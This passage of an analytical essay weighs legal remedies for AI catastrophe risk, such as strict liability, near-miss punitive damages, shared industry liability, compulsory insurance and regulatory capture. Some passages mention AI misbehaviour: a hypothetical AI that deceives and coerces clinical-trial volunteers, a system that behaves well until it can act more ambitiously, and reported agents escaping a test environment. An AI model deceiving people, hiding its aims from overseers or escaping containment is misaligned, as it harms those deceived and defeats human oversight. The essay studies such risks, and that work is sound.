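A court cannot collect damages from a company's valuation. Most of these companies' value lay in algorithms, brands and employees, and Californian law lets employees leave for a competitor. Trout concluded that many of the startups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the $20 billion from investors, but the investors might instead try to withdraw. Trout was more confident about xAI, partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so xAI's victims would have depended on Musk's willingness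 to pay.

These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $13 billion in 2025, and a startup that would have failed the test then may pass it by the end of 2026. The test also becomes much harder as the harm grows. Friedman compares AI catastrophes to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and to the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and doubts that any AI company could pay for either. Trout's figures suggest that the very largest might be able to pay for damage on Katrina's scale. A $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any one of the four giants, and a $16 trillion one would exceed even their market values at the time.

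Trout had argued in earlier work that AI companies' limited assets were the industry's main problem, but came to think otherwise for harms around $20 billion. The basic theory counts only a company's current assets, but owners could also lose its future profits. If a startup with $1 billion in the bank and a $60 billion valuation had to pay $10 billion, its owners would have to give up a large part of the company to new investors or lose all of it. They therefore have far more than $1 billion at stake, even if the victims can collect little.

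Trout thinks competition distorts developers' choices at least as much. Trout guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The guess is not based on measurement, but it agrees with the worked example under strict liability, where no amount of wealth makes the follower in the race install the safeguards. Under negligence, wealth still matters, because a follower with $9 billion installs them and one with $8 billion does not.

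Trout's conclusion is also about the major developers as a group, while free-riding depends on the followers, some of which are much poorer. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and its valuation in mid-2025 was below the $6.7 billion threshold. But wealth does not guarantee care, since Meta could pay almost any plausible judgment and scored only a D+.

### Charging for near misses

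One blunt remedy is to ban any developer that could not pay for the worst accident its model might cause. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could pay for the *expected* harm. A follower with $3 billion that had installed the safeguards could easily cover its expected harm of $100 million, but a rule requiring $10 billion in assets would exclude it. The more common remedy is compulsory insurance, which replaces a rare, ruinous bill with a regular premium.

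Weil proposes instead to make firms pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by charging them extra for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. The drug harms 100 of them, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages would be $10 million. But suppose the jury also finds that deploying a system capable of such deception carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each of the 100 victims $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss.

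In the worked example, this could fully correct the follower's incentives. The follower has only $3 billion, so $7 billion of the accident's harm would go unpaid. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the accident, so that the follower has a 40% chance of one without safeguards and a 10% chance with them. If courts add $700 million to the damages for each near miss, the follower expects to pay an extra $280 million without safeguards and $70 million with them. The safeguards then save it another $210 million on top of the original $90 million, for a total of $300 million, the same as for a company that could pay for all the harm.

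If near misses are no more common than the accident, the extra award has to be $7 billion, and the follower can't pay that either. The safeguards then save it only $180 million in total, so it skips them. Weil accepts this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He reckons that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they cannot deal with the most extreme risks. He told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion. At that maximum, with ten warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages would cover harms up to $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

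The award in the clinical trial may also be too small. A developer that takes a $2 billion risk and is never sued pays nothing, so a $2 billion award covers the risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million per victim. This seems to follow from Weil's own principle that courts should spread the whole uninsurable risk across the cases a developer can pay for.

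American law also restricts punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could seldom prove after an AI accident. Courts also hesitate to award a high multiple of ordinary damages because of the constitutional guarantee of due process, and Weil's $20 million is 200 times each victim's loss. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples and says that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but state courts and legislatures could not override a constitutional limit on the multiple.

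The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and argues that juries need only be right on average, because a developer responds to the amount it expects to pay.

Jury awards that are right on average still make a developer pay too little if it can't afford the largest ones. Suppose half of juries would award $200 million and the other half $3.8 billion, for an average of $2 billion. A developer with $1 billion would pay either $200 million or $1 billion, an average of only $600 million. Bankruptcy caps what the developer pays when an award is too high, so those awards no longer offset the ones that are too low.

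The most serious difficulty is a catastrophe that comes without warning. The system in Weil's example exposed the problem by misbehaving over something fairly small, but Weil acknowledges that one with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it could do something much more ambitious. Developers might also find cheap ways to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making large ones less likely. Weil doubts that either problem is likely, but says that if early warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

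Near-miss damages would also discourage companies from disclosing near misses, and courts cannot award damages for incidents that nobody hears about. OpenAI was open about its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, but a company that expected to pay billions for the catastrophe that might have happened would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages it owed, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already use a similar arrangement in which insurers contribute to a fund that pays policyholders when a competitor fails.

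Victims would clearly be better off, because after the $10 billion accident the follower would pay $3 billion and its rivals would pay the other $7 billion. Friedman also hopes that rivals would police one another, for example by agreeing on common safety practices and outside audits. In the worked example, they would have a financial reason to. The follower's rivals expect to pay $280 million towards its accident if it has no safeguards, and $70 million if it does. Together they would gain $210 million if the follower installed the safeguards, which is more than the $110 million it would need to make the purchase worthwhile.

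But companies can also free-ride on policing. If nine rivals share the bill equally, each gains about $23 million when the follower becomes careful. None of them would pay $110 million to make it careful, and each would like the others to do the policing. A leader that had to cover 60% of the bill would gain $126 million and might act alone.

It is also unclear how rivals could put pressure on a follower that refused to cooperate. Among nuclear operators, the threat of losing a licence backed up peer pressure. Without a similar threat, rivals might have to pay the follower to cooperate. It could ask for the full $200 million, since its rivals would still be $10 million better off. The leaders would then pay for the follower's safeguards as well as their own, and the follower would profit more from free-riding than before.

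Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is to make the follower use up its own assets before anyone else pays. The follower then has exactly as much reason to be careful as it has now, because the safeguards still save it $90 million, so any improvement has to come from its rivals. But Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology, and therefore considers having rivals start paying before the follower's assets run out. If they paid everything above $1 billion, the safeguards would save the follower only $30 million. Friedman suggests that the follower could repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of the lost incentive if it survived and made enough money.

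Friedman would also charge riskier companies a larger share of the bill, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits charges riskier banks more. His suggested formula uses computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, which measure a company's size rather than how careful it is. A leader with excellent safeguards and many customers would therefore owe more than a small follower with no safeguards, and the follower would get no discount for adding any. A formula that counted safeguards would be fairer, but someone would have to inspect them.

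Unlike ordinary liability and mandates, shared liability rewards a leader for publishing its safety research. A leader responsible for one-ninth of the bill would gain about $23 million each time its published method led a follower with $3 billion to install the safeguards. Friedman expects developers to share more of their safety tools for this reason.

The arrangement still depends on courts holding the first company liable, and it cannot collect more than the whole industry has. Friedman replies to critics that moral hazard already exists, because the public now bears whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay, and that other developers are better able than the public to do something about it. That is a good argument for compensating victims from the industry's money, but the arrangement is weaker as a remedy for free-riding, since the careful companies would be paying for the careless one.

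### Why a mandate depends less on wealth

The threat of blocking a release works even if the follower has little money. If the model is worth $1 billion to the follower, losing it costs $1 billion whether the follower has $3 billion in assets or $300 million. A very poor follower might have trouble raising $200 million for the safeguards, but investors would have good reason to lend it the money for a $1 billion release. Shavell therefore lists safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proofness, provided that companies must take the required steps before they begin the activity and that the regulator can determine those steps.

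However, a mandate does not stop a judgment-proof company from taking on too much risk, because the company has to obey the rules but does not have to pay in full for the harm that remains. In the earlier example of a model that would earn $250 million, a follower with $3 billion would pay $200 million for the required safeguards and expect to pay $30 million in damages under strict liability. It would release the model for an expected profit of $20 million, although society would expect to lose $50 million.

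Wealth matters more when a regulator can only impose fines, because a company can't pay a fine, or a court judgment, that exceeds its assets. A regulator that catches a quarter of violations needs a fine of $800 million to deter them. A follower with only $500 million could lose no more than that, so it would face an expected cost of $125 million and would skip the safeguards. Even so, a company needs far less wealth for fines to be effective ($800 million) than for strict liability to be ($6.7 billion), because a regulator can fine a violation even if no accident occurs.

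## Mandatory liability insurance

If a follower with $3 billion in assets releases a model that might cause $10 billion in harm, it has no financial reason to worry about the other $7 billion. Compulsory insurance would give it one, because it could not deploy the model until it had paid an insurer with more money to cover the possible liability.

Suppose the insurer covers all $10 billion and charges a fair premium, equal to its expected loss. The premium is $400 million without safeguards and $100 million with them. The follower saves $300 million in premiums by spending $200 million on safeguards, so it installs them. Slow courts also matter less, because the follower pays the premium now, however long a court takes to rule.

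Insurance does not help when the follower would probably escape liability. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so premiums fall as victims become less likely to win. A fair premium does not stop a race either. The cheaper policy saves the follower $300 million, the same as full strict liability, which was too little to deter a follower that could take $150 million of profit from a rival. The insurer would have no reason to object, since it expects to break even on either policy.

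The insurer must also be able to tell whether a developer has installed the safeguards and whether they work. If it can't, it has to charge every developer the same price. With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, the fair price is $250 million each, which is $150 million more than the careful developers' risk justifies and $150 million less than the careless developers' risk does. Insurance then makes free-riding more profitable, and it can even be worse than no insurance. An uninsured follower with $3 billion would buy safeguards for $50 million because they reduce its expected damages by $90 million, but it would not buy them if it had full cover at a flat price.

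Insurers normally limit what they will pay. With a $5 billion policy, the follower would still lose its own $3 billion in the $10 billion accident. The safeguards cut the fair premium from $200 million to $50 million and the follower's own expected loss from $120 million to $30 million. The total saving of $240 million is still more than the safeguards cost. For this follower, any policy limit above about $3.7 billion is enough to make the safeguards worth buying.

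### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can make a company more or less careful, and Trout sets out a framework for predicting which will happen. Insurers can counter moral hazard by basing each customer's premium on its risk, inspecting its operations, setting a deductible, requiring particular precautions, and refusing claims from customers that break the policy's terms. Harm falls only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

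How much mandatory insurance could help depends on how far companies would fall short of the right amount of care without it. Trout sees the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers do little to punish companies for that risk beforehand and managers tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

Insurers' own incentives determine whether they realise that benefit. They work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. A specialised insurer gets to know the industry it covers, and a mutual, which its customers own, can draw on their knowledge and use peer pressure. Insurers can also free-ride on one another. If one pays to make a developer safer, a competitor can offer that developer a cheaper policy the next year, so an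 insurer with no competitors has more reason to invest in safety. Under negligence, however, a monopoly insurer might prefer the industry's standards to stay low, since courts judge its customers by them, so Trout favours strict liability.

Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes such as critical infrastructure failures or biological weapons attacks. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more in coverage from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. Pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, would not count. Google and Microsoft already use captives, but a captive answers to the developer that owns it and so cannot act as an independent supervisor.

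Trout expects private insurers to refuse policies much larger than $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement that covers many companies and everyday harms, sets limits around $100 million, and allows captive insurers and exclusions. Under that requirement, insurers would compete for customers, wait to learn about the risk from claims, and exclude catastrophes.

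In the worked example, Trout's $2 billion minimum is too low to make the safeguards worthwhile for the follower. They would save it $60 million in premiums and $90 million in its own expected losses, which is $50 million less than they cost. A requirement limited to frontier developers could also miss a follower a few months behind them. Trout suggests that if the law covered smaller developers, they could carry less insurance, in proportion to their activity. But activity, like revenue, is a poor guide to the risk from a company that gives away its model's weights.

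Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an interest in the subject. Trout reports completing the research before joining the company and without its funding.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can supervise AI developers, because cyber insurers have largely failed to supervise their customers' security. Cyber insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire, which often misses technical details such as how the company has set up its encryption. They therefore base most premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security often pays no less, as with the flat premium in the worked example. More thorough inspections might help, but brokers and customers resist them, and an insurer that insists on them may lose business to one that doesn't.

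Cyber insurers also misjudged the overall risk. Claims from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some of the insurers' efforts reduced liability without reducing harm. Lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigation findings off the record so that plaintiffs could not use them, which also made it harder to learn which defences had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to be similarly tempted to require "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court.

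Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain controls to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* goes further, calling cyber insurance a central reason for better security at countless companies. Trout adds that it is cheap to test an AI system by attacking it, whereas nobody could stress-test a working nuclear reactor. Trout agrees with the critics about the lawyers and thinks only legislation can solve that problem, through disclosure rules and clearer liability.

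Trout also argues that crude prices are useful, because a premium based on a company's size still makes it pay more for doing more. In the earlier example, a mandate would let a follower with $3 billion release a model that would earn $250 million before the cost of safeguards and damages, at a loss to society. An insurer that couldn't judge safeguards and charged everyone $400 million would keep that model off the market. But the same premium would also block a model that would earn $350 million, which would be worth releasing with safeguards. Crude prices can therefore slow a race, but they give a follower no reason to be more careful with the models it does release.

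### Oil wells, fuel tanks and cars

Natural experiments in other industries give some idea of which effect is usually stronger. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. The cover was usually a bond, under which another company promises to pay if the producer does not. The amounts could be modest. The bond for a producer with up to ten wells was $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

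Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare small producers, which could previously have escaped large debts through bankruptcy, with large ones. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small producers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the law than in the two years before, while large producers' record did not change. An industry-wide cause, such as a change in the oil price, would probably have affected both groups.

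Some of the improvement came from producers leaving the industry. Insurers priced coverage by each producer's finances and safety record, and many small producers, including those with the worst records, cut output or closed. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production. This is roughly what a remedy for free-riding should do, though it was hard on small firms. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rules complained that many small producers could not find affordable bonds. Companies can also pass on their liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American producers often transfer low-revenue wells to lower-revenue companies, which are less likely to plug them.

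Federal rules require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak. As Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains, an owner can buy at least $1 million of private cover per leak or join a state fund that offers similar protection. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where small firms escape fines after a leak by going bankrupt and where firms ignore preventive safety requirements backed by fines. R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* describes their evidence as a comparison of Michigan, which relied on compulsory private insurance, with Indiana and Illinois, which relied on the state for inspection and clean-up.

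*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin, Kunreuther and White, followed individual tank sites for 14 years and found that replacing a state fund with private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million. The private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

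Compulsory car insurance seems to have had the opposite effect. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and found that road deaths rose when the share of uninsured drivers fell. Because insured and uninsured drivers differ in other ways, they used changes in state law, which pushed people into buying insurance for reasons unrelated to how they drove. The number of states that required insurance rose from 22 in 1975 to 45 in 1997. To isolate the effect of insurance, they left out states and years in which the law also limited lawsuits between drivers.

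An earlier study found no significant effect on deaths, but *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, also links higher minimum cover to more deaths. Cohen and Dehejia separately estimated that "no-fault" laws, which limit lawsuits against drivers, increased deaths by about 6%. Trout recommends "no-fault" liability for AI, but there the term means nearly the opposite, that developers should pay whether or not they were careless.

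Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how much insurers know about the risks they cover. An insurer can find out how old a tank is or how often a driller has broken the rules. In the period Cohen and Dehejia studied, a car insurer could look up a driver's past accidents but could not tell whether the driver was drunk or speeding on a particular evening.

The starting points also differed. Tank owners already had cover from the state fund, so switching to private insurance gave them new incentives without new moral hazard. Uninsured drivers gained protection they had not had before. Texas producers also gained a guarantor, but a company that pays out on a bond can normally recover the money from the producer, so the producer's own assets remain at risk. A reckless driller that cannot afford cover may close, whereas someone who needs a car to get to work will probably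 keep driving.

AI developers resemble tank owners in some respects and drivers in others. An insurer could test how often a follower's filter fails, or inspect the computers that hold the follower's weights. Judging whether a new agent might escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, would be much harder. The harms in these studies were also small. Trout cites the research on fuel tanks as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but the prevented leaks would have cost only about $130,000 each, far below the $100 million loss above which Trout calls an event a catastrophe. Tank insurers could also learn from thousands of leaks, while AI insurers would have to assess the risk of catastrophe without comparable data.

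### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power comes closer in scale. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer of coverage. The Act also caps the industry's total liability for an accident.

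American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums to what the inspectors find. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. Trout reports that this was the right order of magnitude, whereas the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. This is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with few data. It is weaker evidence that they prevent disasters, because the federal government also licenses and inspects every plant, and its inspectors may have contributed more than insurers to the fall in serious incidents since then.

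The liability cap reduces premiums but can weaken the incentive to be careful. With $5 billion of insurance and no cap, the safeguards save the follower $240 million. If the law capped its liability at $5 billion, the follower's own $3 billion would no longer be at risk, so the safeguards would save it only $150 million and it would skip them. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little damage, because companies probably stop adding precautions beyond a certain level of liability.

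A cap on liability is harder to reconcile with Weil's approach. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, together with larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A cap set at the insurable amount would prevent courts from charging developers for those risks, so developers would again pay little for near misses.

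Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models. Allen (2026) points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that America has only about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one federal regulator, and that an accident at one would be a single local event. A fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once. A law for AI would have to specify which of these losses count as one accident and how much each company in the supply chain should pay.

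### The market in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risks. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked American states for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. The states have approved over 80% of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the complaint mentioned AI.

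Specialist insurers, including AIUC, now sell AI policies, but these cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover. In the worked example, a $300 million policy would make the safeguards worth only $9 million in lower premiums, or $99 million if the follower's own $3 billion is also counted. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captive insurers.

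Insurers are reluctant mainly because one failure could produce so many claims. They normally rely on only a few customers having losses in any year, and this fails if all the customers use the same model. They also know little about how customers use AI, and developers have restricted access to some of the most capable models, which makes those models' risks harder to judge.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, suggests that the exclusions could themselves encourage safety, since businesses that cannot insure AI may demand better testing and clearer standards. That would put some pressure on a follower that sells to cautious companies, but it would do little to reduce harm to strangers, which the follower's customers may never have to pay for.

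The shortage may not last. Allen cites two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. He makes four proposals to speed things up:

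- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports of routine ones and compulsory reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure
- a working group of federal and state officials to decide how broad AI exclusions should be, and to make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after private insurers and the AI industry had paid their shares
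- licensed independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers know what they are covering

The nonprofit Fathom paid for Allen's research and developed the idea behind the fourth proposal. The first and fourth proposals address the knowledge problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

For the backstop, Allen draws on a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The report suggests about $500 million of private cover per developer, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The follower's incentive to adopt the safeguards would depend heavily on how the fund divides its costs. If ten developers equally shared all losses above the first $500 million, the safeguards would save the follower $15 million in premiums and about $29 million as its share of the fund's lower losses, far less than the $200 million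 they cost. Most of the benefit would go to its competitors, as it would under Friedman's shared residual liability.

Neither Allen's proposals nor the mandates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU would require developers to buy insurance. Besides Trout and Weil, the idea's prominent supporters include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. But if a legislature required $5 billion of cover from independent insurers tomorrow, even OpenAI would probably be unable to find it, and the requirement would amount to a ban until that much cover became available.

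### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already back private insurers for some risks, such as terrorism, and an AI catastrophe could be too large for any private insurer or industry fund. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the state insure developers against such losses. Any developer whose training run exceeded a threshold of computing power would have to participate and pay a fee for each run.

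In the worked example, a $5 billion policy and the follower's own $3 billion leave $2 billion of the harm unpaid. A fair fee for covering that remainder would be $80 million without safeguards and $20 million with them. Safeguards would therefore save the follower another $60 million, bringing its total saving to $300 million, which is their full value to society.

A flat fee would not increase the saving from taking precautions. Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators paid for the government's protection. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so the only precaution they rewarded was building a smaller plant. The fuel-tank results also support this, since leaks became rarer when private insurers replaced a state fund.

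To set better fees, Trout proposes surveying independent experts and developers about the chance of particular disasters. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward them for honesty. Each person gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and the largest payments go to answers that prove more common than people predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. A developer would still gain by understating its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers.

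Trout recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. This would discourage very large training runs, but it would repeat much of the nuclear fee's mistake unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards. Nobody has tested the method on anything like this scale either, and Trout acknowledges that more evidence is needed. If a catastrophe destroyed the government too, nobody would be left to pay the victims, and the fee would work only as a tax on risk.

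Unlike ordinary insurance, the scheme would also pay for safety research that followers can copy. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add money from the fees, giving more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, quadratic funding, a project that received $40 million from one developer would get no extra money, but a project that received $4 million from each of ten developers would get another $360 million. The $400 million total would cover the research that no single leader could profitably fund in the earlier example. Such generous matching would tempt developers to contribute to one another's projects just to collect the subsidy, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

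### A price or a permit?

Compulsory insurance is a mandate in form, since the state forbids a company to deploy a model without a policy. The state can enforce this requirement fairly easily, because checking an insurance certificate takes much less expertise than checking a safeguard. What the company must do to get the certificate depends on the insurer.

If the insurer charges $400 million without the safeguards and $100 million with them, the follower still decides whether to install them, and the prices reflect what courts are likely to award. Mandatory insurance avoids most of liability's bankruptcy problem but shares its weaknesses in dealing with untraceable harm and races.

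If the insurer instead refuses to cover any model without the safeguards, it acts as a private licensing authority and removes the gain from an early release, as an enforced mandate does. An insurer has good reason to refuse when it can't work out how much the safeguards should lower the premium, or when a single claim could bankrupt it. Both are likely for catastrophes, so compulsory insurance would work mainly as a mandate for those risks and mainly as a liability rule for smaller, more familiar harms.

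An insurer has an advantage over a regulator because its own money is at stake. It has little reason to demand a measure that costs $200 million and prevents only $100 million of harm, especially if the developer could switch to a competitor. But as Allen acknowledges, insurers do not answer to voters and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. They would have no reason to require safeguards against election interference if nobody could sue over it. Their losses are also capped at the policy limit, so an insurer that has sold $5 billion of cover would lose no more from a $1 trillion catastrophe than from a $10 billion accident.

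## Which remedy industry can more easily capture

A regulator answers to voters, at least indirectly, but the companies it supervises may influence it more than voters do. Companies can also influence judges and legislators, so liability is open to capture too.

An industry captures a rule when its influence makes the rule, or the way officials enforce it, better for companies and worse for society. This definition is more useful for comparing remedies than the broader one critics often use, which counts any rule a company supports. If a leading company lobbied for a law requiring the $200 million safeguards in the worked example, that would not be capture, even if the law also hurt its rivals, because the safeguards prevent $300 million of expected harm.

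Leaders can make a rule too expensive for followers to meet. Suppose they persuade a regulator to require another $250 million of tests, which the leaders have already done and which make no model safer. A follower whose model would earn $400 million before the cost of safeguards and damages would have to spend $450 million in total to comply, so it stays out of the market. Its free-riding ends because it no longer puts anyone at risk, but society loses a model that would have been worth $100 million after paying for the safeguards and the remaining expected harm.

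The industry as a whole can also capture a rule by making it too weak for every firm, which leaves free-riding in place. If the law requires only a published plan, the follower can still release its model with a 4% chance of the accident, and the leader has less reason to keep its own safeguards.

### Many courts and one agency

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. In Stigler's theory, a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake.

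In the worked example, a law abolishing liability would save a wealthy follower $300 million: $200 million it would otherwise spend on safeguards and $100 million in expected damages. The public would then face $400 million in uncompensated expected harm, or about $1.20 per American. The follower would hire lobbyists to get the law passed, and hardly anyone would write to Congress to oppose it because each person would lose so little.

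Stigler was writing about legislatures and agencies. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts may be harder to influence because tort cases go to many courts in different states, while a central agency is a single target. They add that rich AI companies might still influence the law in several states at once.

A recent example supports the worry about a single agency. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. This is political control rather than capture by industry, but it means that a company with connections in the White House might not need connections at the centre.

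Mandates do not have to depend on one agency, however. A developer that won over California's Attorney General would still have to deal with New York's new office and the European Commission. Much of the advantage people attribute to courts comes from having many decision-makers, which regulation can also have unless Congress overrides the states.

Courts are also less scattered than they seem. Companies can't easily lobby jurors, because they don't know who the jurors will be until the trial, but a state's supreme court can settle a legal question for the whole state, and many states elect their judges. In West Virginia, the chief executive of Massey Coal spent about $3 million to help a candidate win a seat on the state's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. The new judge then joined a 3–2 majority in Massey's favour. The US Supreme Court ruled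 in 2009 that he should have stood aside. The state court reheard the case without him and still sided with Massey, so his vote may not have mattered. Even so, $3 million is small compared with the damages in the worked example.

### Large penalties are worth escaping

Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, give a reason to expect that wealthy defendants will sometimes find courts easier to subvert than regulators. They wanted to explain why the United States, which had relied on private lawsuits to control business, turned to regulation between 1887 and 1917. In their model, a company facing a penalty either pays it or subverts justice, whichever is cheaper. Subversion can be legal, such as lobbying and hiring expensive lawyers, or illegal, such as bribery. Raising the penalty above the cost of subversion therefore adds no deterrence.

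This matters more for liability, which needs much larger penalties than a mandate does. The table applies this reasoning to a follower that could afford any penalty and has nothing to gain from an early release.

| Remedy | How much subversion must cost before the follower installs the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $6.7 billion |
| Negligence | $5 billion |
| Mandate with fines, when the regulator catches a quarter of violations | $800 million |
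| Mandate that blocks every release without the safeguards | $200 million |

If the follower could escape any penalty for $1 billion, both mandates would work and neither liability rule would. Strict liability would do as well as the fines only if courts were more than eight times as expensive to subvert as the regulator.

Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that liability works well where subverting the law is very expensive, and that regulation works better where subversion is somewhat cheaper. Where subversion is very cheap, a country may do best with neither, since companies would waste money on subversion and cause the harm anyway. They suggest that the growth of railways and other giant companies moved the United States from conditions that suited liability towards conditions that suited regulation, because those companies had more to gain from escaping the law and more money to spend on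 it.

A follower today is unlikely to bribe a federal judge, but hiring better lawyers could also weaken strict liability. If they reduced its chance of losing in court from 100% to 60%, the safeguards would save it only $180 million, and it would skip them.

The model supports mandates less strongly when industry influences the rule itself. An agency that industry has captured can excuse every follower for years, while a company that subverts a trial escapes only one judgment and may lose the next case in another state. The table is therefore a better guide to individual cases than to lobbying over what the law should be.

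### One statute can end liability

Companies can escape liability without influencing any court if they persuade a legislature to block lawsuits against them, as American gun makers did in 2005. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties had sued the industry, partly over how it designed and sold its guns. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed to adopt safety measures in return for relief from some of the lawsuits. The measures included locks and work on guns that only their owners could fire. Other manufacturers refused, and customers boycotted Smith & Wesson over the agreement.

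Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocked most lawsuits against manufacturers and dealers over crimes committed with their guns and ended many cases already in progress. The law mainly benefited companies that had refused the safety measures, because they no longer had to fear those lawsuits.

The Act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception against Remington, whose insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred a lawsuit by the Mexican government against American gun companies.

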